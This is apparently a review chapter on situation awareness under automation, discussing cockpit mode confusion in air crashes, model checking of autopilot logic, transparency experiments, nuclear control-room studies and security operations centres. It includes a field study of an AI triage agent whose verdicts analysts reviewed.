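On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Pilots of such an aircraft used the same knob and small window to set its descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. A descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as −3.3 and one of 3,300 feet per minute as −33. Sarter and Woods describe a display of this kind and note that the two targets look almost the same on the panel, although they sound quite different when spoken.

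The crew may have meant to enter 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. At a ground speed of 140 knots, that angle gives a descent of about 820 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending four times as fast as the crew intended. Endsley lists the accident only as a "possible" mode awareness error, which is reasonable because the settings can't prove what the crew intended. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed in four digits.

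Before a crash at Bangalore in 1990, the mode changed in a less obvious way. The aircraft entered open descent, a mode in which the engines go to idle, the autopilot lowers the nose to hold the chosen speed, and altitude limits in the programmed route do not apply. One of the three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off, which it began to do within 200 feet of its previous target. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise he was within those 200 feet, so he did not expect an ordinary adjustment to change the mode. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

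Better labelling could have prevented the error suspected at Strasbourg, where the same digits had two meanings. The problem at Bangalore is harder to fix with a label, because the effect of the pilot's action depended on a state that the autopilot had entered by itself a moment earlier.

### Running the machine and the mental model together

Designers can search for traps like the one at Bangalore before anyone flies the aircraft. They describe the system as a state machine, a list of possible states with rules for how each event moves the system between them. They then write a second, simpler state machine for what the user believes, and run the two together.

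Let *s* be the machine's state and *u* the user's belief. When an event *e* occurs, the pair changes as follows:

(*s*, *u*) → (*M*(*s*, *e*), *U*(*u*, *e*)).

*M* contains the machine's actual rules and *U* the user's idea of them. The user doesn't need to know everything about the machine's state *s*, so the designer also defines a function *f*(*s*) that picks out what matters to the user, such as whether the aircraft will level off. A potential surprise is any pair (*s*, *u*) that the system can reach in which *u* ≠ *f*(*s*).

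Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann used a related method to test whether a display gives its user enough information. Suppose two autopilot states look identical on the screen, but pressing the same button leads to a different mode from each. Even an attentive, well-trained pilot could not reliably predict the result from the screen, so this failure of projection results from the design.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied the approach to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators. Everett Palmer had described the incident, which occurred in an MD-88. The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after breaking off a landing, and air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The events then ran as follows:

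1. The captain set 5,000 feet on the panel, which armed the altitude capture, the function that makes the aircraft stop climbing there. He chose a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute.
2. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. The capture stayed armed.
3. Three seconds later, the autopilot began the gradual process of levelling off. It entered its capture mode and, in doing so, disarmed the capture function.
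4. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This took the autopilot out of its capture mode, and nothing was left to stop the climb.
5. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the autopilot levelled the aircraft off at about 5,500.

His explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and he had then unknowingly cancelled it. The only sign was a small window that had changed from "ALT" to blank. No one could have reacted within a tenth of a second, but at the new rate of climb he still had nearly 15 seconds to notice the change before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

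To find the trap automatically, Rushby modeled only the autopilot's current climb mode and whether the capture was armed, leaving out the actual speeds and altitudes. He then assumed, plausibly, that the pilot believes an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot disarms it. The autopilot will actually level off if the capture is armed or the autopilot is in its capture mode, so that condition is *f*(*s*). A program tried every possible order of events and produced this sequence in about a quarter of a second.

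| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | What the pilot believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | It will not |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | It will |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | It will |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | It will |

In the third row, the pilot is still right about whether the aircraft will level off, although her understanding of the automation is already out of date. Testing her only on that outcome would not reveal the problem. After her next action, her outdated understanding leads her to make a false prediction.

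Nancy Leveson and Palmer had proposed the obvious repair, which is to keep the capture armed until the aircraft reaches its target altitude. Rushby made this change and ran the program again, and it found another automation surprise. If the pilot set the aircraft to hold its present altitude while the capture was armed, the repaired system would unexpectedly disarm the capture. He then changed the rule so that holding altitude suspended the capture instead of disarming it.

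A third run showed that if the pilot pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off, the capture would disarm but it would level off anyway. He made the system ignore the button at that stage. The next run covered all seven remaining states and showed no disagreement.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could flip at random. The program found many errors. He then added a light that was on whenever the capture was armed, and assumed that the pilot looked at it before every action. With these changes, the pilot always predicted the effect of her actions correctly. The assumption is generous, since the captain in the incident moved the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed, too soon to have checked a light.

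A designer could also use the method to check whether a training manual describes the system accurately enough, or whether a pilot's habits from one aircraft would mislead her in another. If even the simplest adequate mental model needs very many states, the system may be too complicated for people to operate reliably.

But the search tests only the beliefs that a designer thinks of. Rushby invented his pilot's mental model and says he has no idea whether his autopilot matches the real one. His method also leaves out attention and the difficulty of recalling the right model under pressure. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the exhaustive search with a simulation of pilot and aircraft over time.

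The method also needs a system whose states and rules someone can write down, so it suits an autopilot much better than a program built on a language model. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that established tests assume behaviour is stable and can be specified, and that AI agents weaken both assumptions. They also argue that opacity, adaptation and delegation erode the operator's mental model.

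### Displaying the machine's state, reasons and predictions

When designers can't remove a trap, they can try to make the machine easier to follow. Transparency is the display of an automated system's state, reasons and expected next steps to its supervisor. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the best-known scheme in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Its three levels are modelled on Endsley's. The table gives invented examples of what such a display could have shown the MD-88's captain.

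| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's goal, plan and current state | Climbing at 4,000 feet a minute, altitude capture off |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it works under | Capture cancelled because vertical speed changed during levelling off |
| 3 | Expected outcomes and how uncertain they are | Will pass 5,000 feet in 12 to 14 seconds without levelling off |

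The three levels match Wiener's questions almost exactly, but they describe the display rather than the supervisor's understanding of it. The captain could have read the third line aloud without understanding why the climb would continue, and in Endsley's terms he might only have perceived a message.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Joseph Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested the scheme by adding one level at a time. Participants directed a group of uncrewed vehicles on simulated missions, and a software agent recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions. The first level gave basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also added its projections. The agent's advice was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside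 information, such as the commander's intent, so participants who always followed it would do badly.

People made better decisions as transparency increased, and they trusted the agent more and found it easier to use. Their workload and response times did not rise, although earlier studies had found increases in both. This is good evidence that the extra information helped people decide when to follow advice. It is weaker evidence about projection, because the study measured whether they chose the right plan. Since each block added to the one before, the benefit of the last step could also have depended on the reasons already being on the screen.

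More explanation does not always help. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Julia Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy of three vehicles with advice from a route-planning agent that was right about two-thirds of the time. Participants who saw the agent's reasons performed better than those who saw none, and accepted bad advice less often. A third group saw even more of the reasoning, but performed worse and accepted more bad advice. The additional detail may have made the advice look better founded than it was, or people may have given up trying to evaluate it.

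Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2024). The overall trend favoured transparency, though results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. They call the effect on awareness and performance promising, with no added workload, when people respond to a machine's proposals or actively supervise it. This conclusion does not cover the experiments in which people only monitored. If transparency works least well there, that would be a problem, because people who only watch are most at risk of falling out of the loop. Trials with professional operators in control rooms provide a further test.

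Luke Strickland, Shayne Loft and Monica Tatasciore tested the effects of showing an automated system's reasons and its confidence separately in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024). Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission and could accept or reject automated advice. With high transparency, they judged the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. Some participants also saw whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This made no overall difference to their accuracy, although they rejected more of both the bad and the good advice when confidence was lower.

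The third level of Chen's scheme includes uncertainty, but a confidence rating can make a supervisor more cautious in general without helping her tell which recommendation is wrong. To do that, she needs to know what the uncertainty is about.

### Whether displayed projections improve the supervisor's own

A displayed projection, such as the conflict warning on an air traffic controller's screen, can raise a supervisor's score on projection probes without making her better at predicting. It still helps while it is correct, because a captain with 12 seconds to spare can use them for something more urgent than reconstructing the autopilot's logic. It becomes dangerous when it is wrong or leaves something out.

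A Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 after its crew selected the wrong radio beacon in the flight management system. According to Endsley, they wanted to fly to a beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with the letter R. They entered R, but in the system's database R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and spent several more trying to understand what had happened. They then turned back towards their course and were still descending when the ground proximity warning sounded.

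The cockpit map gave the crew a projection of the planned route, drawn as a magenta line. It showed the horizontal path clearly but did not show the vertical path directly, and it showed no terrain. Endsley notes that the pilots were aware of their altitude but gave no sign of knowing how close they were to the mountains. They corrected the error that the display made visible. A machine's projection can include only what its designers built into it, and a supervisor who relies on it may stop considering what it leaves out.

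Such displays could plausibly also teach pilots how the automation works. Sarter and Woods argue that weak feedback keeps pilots from correcting their mental models through experience. A pilot who saw each prediction beside its reason, and then saw what happened, might gradually learn the autopilot's rules and begin to anticipate changes without help. She seems less likely to learn them from outcomes alone. But the main results of the transparency experiments concern whether people used advice correctly at the time, and do not establish that anyone learned to predict better.

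Testing whether displayed projections improve people's own ability to project would take a different experiment. Two groups could use the same automation for several sessions, one with displayed projections and one without, and then both would predict its next actions with the projections switched off. Some questions should cover things the display had never forecast, such as terrain, or what the automation would do if one input changed. If the first group did better, the display would have improved their own projection. They could also do worse, because they would have had less reason to practise.

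## Operators of nuclear and process plants

A nuclear power station runs largely by itself. Automatic controllers keep temperatures, pressures and water levels near their targets, other programs operate groups of pumps and valves in sequence, and a protection system shuts the reactor down if a critical value goes out of bounds. A small crew, typically a reactor operator, a turbine operator and a shift supervisor, supervises this from a control room. They can check thousands of parameters, far more than anyone could watch, and have written procedures for most situations, including emergencies.

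Physical processes in a plant are often slower than those in a cockpit. Opening a valve may not affect a temperature elsewhere for ten minutes, so crews often have time to think, but they need to notice a trend well before it sets off an alarm. They also depend on each other's knowledge. Savchenko, Medema and colleagues observe that operators who move from large shared alarm panels to personal workstations concentrate on their own screens and interact less, so they have to work harder to maintain a shared understanding of the plant's state.

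### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. Pressure in the cooling system had risen, so a relief valve opened to let steam out. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours.

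The crew had several signs of the leak and an innocent explanation for each.

| What the instruments showed | What the crew believed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light was off | The valve had closed | The command to open had ended, but the valve was still open |
| The pipe beyond the valve was hot | The valve had leaked a little for some time | Steam was still escaping |
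| Pressure was low, but the water level in the pressuriser was high | The cooling system held too much water | Steam bubbles in the system were pushing water into the pressuriser |

The pressuriser is a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The operators had been trained not to let it fill completely, and they had no gauge for the water level in the reactor. They therefore cut back the emergency cooling water, which had started automatically. *NLP-Based Approach for Predicting HMI State Sequences Towards Monitoring Operator Situational Awareness* (Singh and Mahmoud, 2020) attributes this error to ambiguous indicators. By the time a newly arrived supervisor got the crew to close a backup valve, the reactor was badly damaged, and about half of its core melted.

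The crew's failure was mainly one of comprehension. They read the pressure and the level correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from the two together about the state of the plant, so they expected the wrong danger. The valve light made this mistake much easier to make, because it showed the control system's command rather than the valve's actual position. The true explanation looks more obvious in hindsight than it was to the crew, who also had over a hundred alarms to deal with.

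### Asking operators about trends

Operators mostly need to know whether a value is rising or falling and whether it is normal. If researchers had frozen a simulation of the accident and asked for the exact pressure, they would have learned little about whether the crew understood the plant. In 1995 Hogg and colleagues at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, published a version of SAGAT for this kind of work, the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI). Operators answer questions about how each parameter compares with the recent past and with its normal state, and how it will change in the next few minutes.

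Researchers score the answers using signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to detect changes from her readiness to report them. Suppose an operator answers twenty questions about the recent past. Eight of the parameters have changed and twelve have not. She correctly reports six of the changes, but also reports changes in three parameters that stayed the same. Her hit rate *H* is 6/8, or 0.75, and her false alarm rate *F* is 3/12, or 0.25. A common index of sensitivity, for cases where *H* is at least as large as *F*, is

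*A*′ = ½ + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*) / (4*H*(1 − *F*)).

Her score is 0.5 + (0.5 × 1.5)/(4 × 0.75 × 0.75), or 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A colleague who answered "no change" to everything would get twelve of the twenty questions right, or 60%. But his hit rate and false alarm rate would both be zero, so researchers would assign him a score of 0.5.

SACRI's questions about the next few minutes test projection directly. The Three Mile Island crew might have done well on questions about the recent past, since they knew the pressure had fallen and the level had risen. They would probably have done worse on questions about what came next, because they believed the valve was closed. But each SACRI question covers only one parameter, so a low score for prediction would not reveal the mistaken belief behind it.

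Nathan Lau, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later developed the Process Overview Measure, which focuses on what operators learn by monitoring a plant. Operators answer questions about changes in parameters that process experts consider important to the scenario. This should keep trivial changes from dominating the score, but it makes the result depend more on the experts' judgement. Jamieson and Skraaning say that no measure of awareness, including theirs, has yet been validated well enough for process control.

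### A mock chemical plant in Idaho

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments at Idaho National Laboratory, which was preparing for reactors with more automation than today's. The researchers built a simulated chemical plant that people without nuclear training could run. Participants kept seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits while supplying two customers.

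The first experiment, with 101 psychology students, found no difference in awareness between levels of automation. The students had only an hour, and many lost control of the plant and never regained it. The second experiment used sixteen laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators, and gave them ten hours each. They had to run the plant for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before starting the main experiment.

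Each participant used four levels of automation. At the intermediate level, the computer suggested corrections and carried them out if the participant agreed. With adaptable automation, participants chose which parts of the plant to hand over. The researchers sometimes changed a customer's order and sometimes made a pump fail in a way the automation could not handle. Three times in each twenty-minute run, they froze the simulation to ask participants which of the seven values were out of range and what had happened in the last three minutes.

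| Automation | Seconds out of range, minute after an order change | Seconds out of range, minute after a fault | Present state (out of 7) | Recent events (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 | 6.83 | 5.81 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 | 6.94–6.95 | 5.74 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 | 6.94–6.95 | 5.74 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 | 6.94–6.95 | 5.73 |

The performance figures fit the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves performance in routine conditions but worsens it after a failure. However, part of the delay after faults may simply be the time people needed to switch an automatic pump to manual before correcting it. People already in manual control could adjust the pump at once.

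Le Blanc and colleagues conclude that more automation also led to poorer awareness, but their data hardly support this. Almost all participants answered almost all the questions correctly. Scores for recent events fell by only 0.08 points out of 6 from manual to automatic operation, and scores for the present state rose. The researchers acknowledge that the rise may mean little, because "nothing is out of range" is an easy answer when the automation keeps everything in range. They report no significance tests for these differences, and they did not ask participants to predict what would happen next.

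### Licensed crews at Halden

Halden's simulators reproduce a full control room, and licensed operators work in them as crews. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four studies of automation in control room simulators, three of them at Halden, and found little of what they had expected from level of automation theory.

In a 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of how many automatic devices were active and for how long. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on how they combined the figures. A plant has many devices that act on different parts of the process at once, so it may have no single degree of automation.

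In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers combined awareness and performance scores, observers' judgements and interviews to identify when crews had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases among 144, but after experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected harm to performance was absent. The study was an exploratory one of high automation, so it gives weaker evidence than a comparison with manual control would.

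The other two studies did compare degrees of automation. Both used a computerised procedure system, which can display the steps of a written procedure, check whether the plant meets each step's conditions and, at the highest levels of automation, carry out the steps.

| | French simulator, 2002 | Halden, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Mostly engineers, working alone | Eight crews of licensed operators |
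| Conditions | Three | Four |
| Routine performance | Better with automation | Not measured |
| Performance after a failure | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Workload | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Awareness | No significant effect | Higher with automation |
| Feeling out of the loop | Not reported | Worse with automation |

The French results should count for little here. The statistics imply only six participants, who did not have to use the procedure system at all. (One table in the slides describes them as licensed operators, but the account of the experiment says that most were not.)

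The Halden experiment, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, is much stronger. It also involved a relief valve that stuck open. Each crew spent about half an hour testing the pressure relief system by opening and closing sixteen pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve open. The automated procedure could not continue, and the crew were supposed to close a second valve to block the leak. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then brought the relief system back into use, and later the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the same fault again. Every crew worked through four variants of this scenario, one with each degree of automation.

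Automation had no detectable effect on how fast or how well crews responded. Operators' awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning report that automation explained 30% of the variation in awareness, but that figure comes from a test for a steady upward trend. The overall comparison of the four conditions implies only about 11%, with a p-value of .05. The analysis also appears to treat the 22 operators as independent cases, although those in the same crew shared a plant and talked to each other.

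### Was it a proper test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended their model with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and have continued the argument since.

Much of the dispute is about how the researchers measured awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important each of eight parameters had been, and the researchers checked whether these ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues rightly object that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. At Three Mile Island, for example, no operator would have called the relief valve unimportant, but they did not realize it was stuck open.

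Jamieson and Skraaning reply that they wanted to avoid interrupting realistic work, and that the fault recurred throughout the scenario, so operators did not have to recall an isolated event. They also point out that Onnasch and colleagues accepted indirect measures of awareness in their meta-analysis. Their complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't make their own measure better. Ratings collected at the end cannot show what operators knew when the valve stuck or what they expected to happen. The reported rise in awareness is therefore poor evidence that automation helped operators comprehend or predict the state of the plant.

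Wickens and colleagues also argue that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. Their model concerns failures of the automation, such as a procedure system that recommends a wrong step, but in the experiment a valve failed and the procedure system worked as designed. An aid that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a fault. Endsley agrees with them on most other points but not on this one, since many real automation failures start with a fault elsewhere in the plant. From the crew's point of view, the automation had stopped and they had to find out why. The experiment seems relevant to that common situation, but it provides little evidence about automation that confidently gives bad advice.

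Jamieson and Skraaning have the stronger argument about statistical power. Eight crews could easily have been too few to show a difference in performance. But when Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which raised their estimate of the test's power to 94%, they still found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one. Endsley suspects that crews came to expect the stuck valve after the first scenario, but some never found the solution, and others found it in one scenario and were slow to apply it in the next.

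The remaining objections are that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to what the operators said. With more automation, operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty and poorer cooperation with the system, and both effects were clearly significant. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar automation. This is possible, but the evidence that awareness had improved came from the same operators' ratings of importance, so it would be odd to dismiss one set of opinions and rely heavily on the other.

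The experiment gives good reason to doubt that automation always makes professional crews much worse at handling a failure, but it doesn't settle how automation affects their awareness.

### From students to professional operators

Jamieson and Skraaning's case against the model does not depend on one experiment. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the eighteen experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. They list awareness results for three of those four, and none of the three found a significant effect. They also doubt that more data of the same kind would help, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that are essentially unpredictable from the behaviour of their parts.

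The three null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because two of the studies, one with six participants and another with three in each condition, were too small to detect any but very large effects. The shortage of professional participants is a more serious problem for applying the lumberjack effect to a power station.

Shayne Loft gives a more specific reason why laboratory results may not apply to plants, and he includes his own experiments in the criticism. In experiments, automation usually fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when it will. In the aviation and defence settings he has observed, reliability depends on circumstances, and experienced people learn which ones cause problems. If he is right, ordinary laboratory tasks remove the patterns that experts would use for projection. These tasks could therefore make automation seem more harmful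 to prediction than it is in a plant whose operators have learned when it tends to fail.

Researchers can test whether findings from students hold for operators by giving both groups the same task. Ulrich did this with Rancor, a simplified simulation of nuclear process control, and measured students' and operators' awareness with probes modelled on SAGAT and SACRI. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored three large experiments with novices, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator to check how far the earlier findings held. The most useful test of the lumberjack effect would also vary the degree of automation and make some failures predictable from the state of the plant.

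### Transparent displays and highly automated plants

Skraaning and Jamieson have also tested transparency with licensed operators in the Halden simulator. They reported in 2021 that showing crews what the automation was doing could improve their performance, though the benefit varied with the kind of automation and display. Their methods were similar to those in the disputed experiment, and the article won a prize from the field's main professional society. They have since urged colleagues to temper their enthusiasm for transparency, and complain that researchers often use the word too vaguely. Their caution seems sensible, because a plant's automation does far more than a crew could follow, even if designers displayed all of it.

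Newer support systems display forecasts too. Idaho National Laboratory has developed one that detects abnormal conditions, diagnoses faults, predicts future plant states and recommends actions. A correct prediction that the core was about to lose its cover of water would have greatly helped an operator at Three Mile Island. But a system that treated the valve's command signal as its actual position would have made the same mistake as the crew, and its forecast might have made them more confident that they were right.

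Research for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines how degraded digital controls and displays, including those that provide diagnoses and predictions, affect operators. It also develops guidance for reviewing whether a control room's displays help people detect and manage the degradation. Remote operation would make this work more urgent, because a distant crew may have only the instruments, while a crew on site can often send someone to look at a suspect pump.

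Experiments on degrees of automation do not address how the crew of a highly automated plant should communicate with the automation. Jamieson and Skraaning ask whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents, each in charge of part of the plant, or with one agent that coordinates the rest. They also ask whether one operator should handle the exchanges or the whole crew should follow them. One coordinating agent would be easier to keep up with, but it could hide a disagreement between two subsystems that would have warned the crew of a fault. Having one operator handle the exchanges would save the others time, but only that operator would know what the automation was about to do.

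## Security operations centres and software incident response

People who defend computer networks or repair online services rely on logs, which are records that programs write of their own activity, and on alerts, which other programs raise when that activity matches a rule. They can't send someone to look at the problem, as a plant's crew can with a suspect pump. A security operations centre is a team that reviews these alerts and decides which ones indicate an intrusion.

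Endsley's definition of situation awareness refers to a volume of space, but physical distance matters little in a network. How close two machines are depends on which accounts can log in to them. Someone with a stolen password can open a server on another continent. Two laptops on the same desk may be unable to reach each other.

Software can reconfigure itself in seconds, so people often learn of a change only after it is complete. Security analysts also face opponents who hide. Intruders who use a stolen password look much like its owner, and they may delete the logs that would reveal them. A lack of alerts can therefore mean either that nothing is happening or that intruders have avoided detection.

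### The three levels for a security analyst

Suppose an alert shows that a laptop in the finance department contacted an unfamiliar address at 2:14 in the morning. At 2:31 the owner's account logs in to a file server for the first time in a year. Perception is seeing both facts. Comprehension is recognising that they belong to one intrusion and that somebody has probably stolen the owner's password. Projection is anticipating that the intruder will copy the files or target the backups next. The analyst also has to consider how the intruder will respond to her actions, since an intruder who loses one account may have another ready.

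Researchers define the levels differently. *A Survey on Threat Situation Awareness Systems* (2021) includes in its first level an awareness of whether the data are complete, truthful and fresh, which is a sensible addition when a log may be missing. But it puts estimates of an attack's future damage under comprehension, whereas Endsley would call them projection. Researchers using different definitions could therefore score the same answer at different levels.

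*Cyber Situation Awareness with Active Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2019) reports that analysts often cope with large amounts of uncertain data by recalling similar incidents, and that this biases their decisions. It also argues that intrusion detection research has concentrated on single events and done little to help analysts understand the situation. Experts in other fields, such as firefighting, also match patterns from memory, but security analysts face attackers who try to make their activity look harmless.

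### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Let *p* be the share of events that are malicious, *H* the detector's hit rate and *F* its false alarm rate. The chance that an alert is genuine is

*pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of them malicious, and the detector flags nine of the ten along with one harmless event in a thousand. The analysts get about 1,009 alerts a day, of which 0.9% are genuine. At five minutes each, the alerts would take 84 hours of work a day. An analyst who dismissed every alert without reading it would be correct about 99% of them but would miss all the attacks.

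Analysts therefore begin with triage, a quick sorting of alerts into those that need investigation and those that don't. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) surveys 119 publications on using AI to reduce the burden. It divides the methods into filtering alerts, ranking them, linking related ones, and using generative AI to add information to them. A program that links the laptop alert to the file server login does part of the analyst's comprehension for her. If a program wrongly filters out the laptop alert, it removes a fact she needed to perceive.

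### How researchers measure cyber awareness

*Kinetic and Cyber* (2015) compared awareness on the battlefield with awareness in networks. In war games, soldiers scored better when they assessed the situation more accurately. Cyber security researchers also believed that awareness mattered, but did not yet have quantitative evidence that it improved outcomes such as timely intrusion detection.

The main review of the field since then, *Understanding Situation Awareness in SOCs, A Systematic Literature Review* (Ofte and Katsikas, 2022), found that most studies start from Endsley's three levels, though some research on new tools has no theoretical basis. A few of the tool studies use precise, specialised measures of awareness, but Ofte and Katsikas think the field generally relies too heavily on indirect ones. An indirect measure infers awareness from something else, such as how fast an analyst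 closes an alert, and she may close it fast because she understands it or because she is tired of it. Self-ratings are an easy alternative, but they mostly reflect confidence.

Good probes would need a list of what analysts have to know. Such a list existed for air traffic controllers by 1994. *The awareness of operators* presents what it describes as the first goal-directed task analysis in a security operations centre for critical infrastructure, based on interviews with operators and their leaders, incident reports and observation of their work. With such a list, an experimenter could script an attack on a simulated network, stop it halfway and ask analysts which machines the intruder controls. In a live centre, the experimenter often could not mark the answers, because nobody would know how many intrusions had gone undetected.

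### AI assistants that investigate alerts

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a university's security operations centre, where two researchers worked as analysts for fourteen months and built an AI agent to help with triage (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*). The agent reads an alert, searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can't change anything on the network. During the last four months, six experienced analysts used it voluntarily, and the researchers compared its drafts with the analysts' final reports on 108 alerts.

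Analysts used some or all of the draft's text in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in only 67%.

| Verdict in the AI's draft | Alerts | Analyst's verdict: benign | Analyst's verdict: uncertain | Analyst's verdict: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The middle row is the best sign that analysts were thinking for themselves. Of the 26 uncertain cases they closed as benign, 15 involved the same kind of tunnel, a service for reaching a private computer from the internet. Each looked odd on its own, but the analysts knew that students on this network routinely set up such tunnels. The agent had no tool for finding this out. The bottom row shows seven drafts that analysts rejected outright. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the agent, which had mistaken malware mentioned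 in the alert's documentation for malware on the computer.

The top row is more worrying because analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts, and any intrusion the agent missed would probably be among them. Nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's reasoning influenced the analysts. Their agreement with the agent is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, though the analysts may have been right every time.

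The agent became popular when it began attaching screenshots from the sources it had consulted; in the four weeks before that, analysts had tried it on only three alerts. A screenshot lets an analyst confirm a finding without repeating the search, but it doesn't show what the agent failed to look for. Across the 108 alerts, analysts demanded more evidence for six, pointed out a missed step in four and asked for an explanation of one. They could read the agent's reasoning as it worked, so the single request for an explanation doesn't prove they lacked interest in it.

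The most frequent users saved an estimated 30–50% of the time they said they usually spent on an alert. The study measured use and time, but not what the analysts understood. An analyst could file a correct report without being able to say what had happened on the machine or what to expect next.

Other studies with working analysts leave the same gap. Banstola and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kramer and others in which 18 analysts worked with AI summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries written by the AI alone often contained errors or left out critical details, while those written jointly with analysts took less effort and were more readable and consistent. These results concern the quality of the summaries. Singh and others examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to language models over ten months. The analysts mainly wanted help with interpreting raw data and wording reports,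 and made the decisions themselves. It is clear from the questions that they were looking for understanding, but not whether they gained it.

Two projects come closer to a controlled test, but neither has yet tested analysts. *ContextBuddy* (2025) is an AI aid that picks out the information most relevant to an alert. Its evaluation measured the accuracy of non-experts' decisions as well as their speed, confidence, trust and mental load. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners but leaves it for future work. Accuracy is a better guide to understanding than speed, but people can be accurate by copying a correct answer. Researchers would learn more about an analyst's understanding by hiding the AI's draft and asking what the intruder had reached.

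### What responders can see of a software system

Engineers who repair online services face many of the same difficulties, usually without an attacker. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes a March 2017 workshop where about twenty people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University discussed three incidents the companies had contained.

The report draws a line between people and running software. Screens, keyboards and other interfaces make up the line, and nobody sees or touches anything below it directly. An engineer who checks a database reads one program's answer to a question about another program. She infers the rest from her mental model, which covers only part of the system, contains mistakes and goes out of date as colleagues change things. The report also cites "Woods' theorem", which holds that any one person's model becomes rapidly less accurate as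 a system grows more complex. (It's a generalisation from experience and not a theorem in the mathematical sense.)

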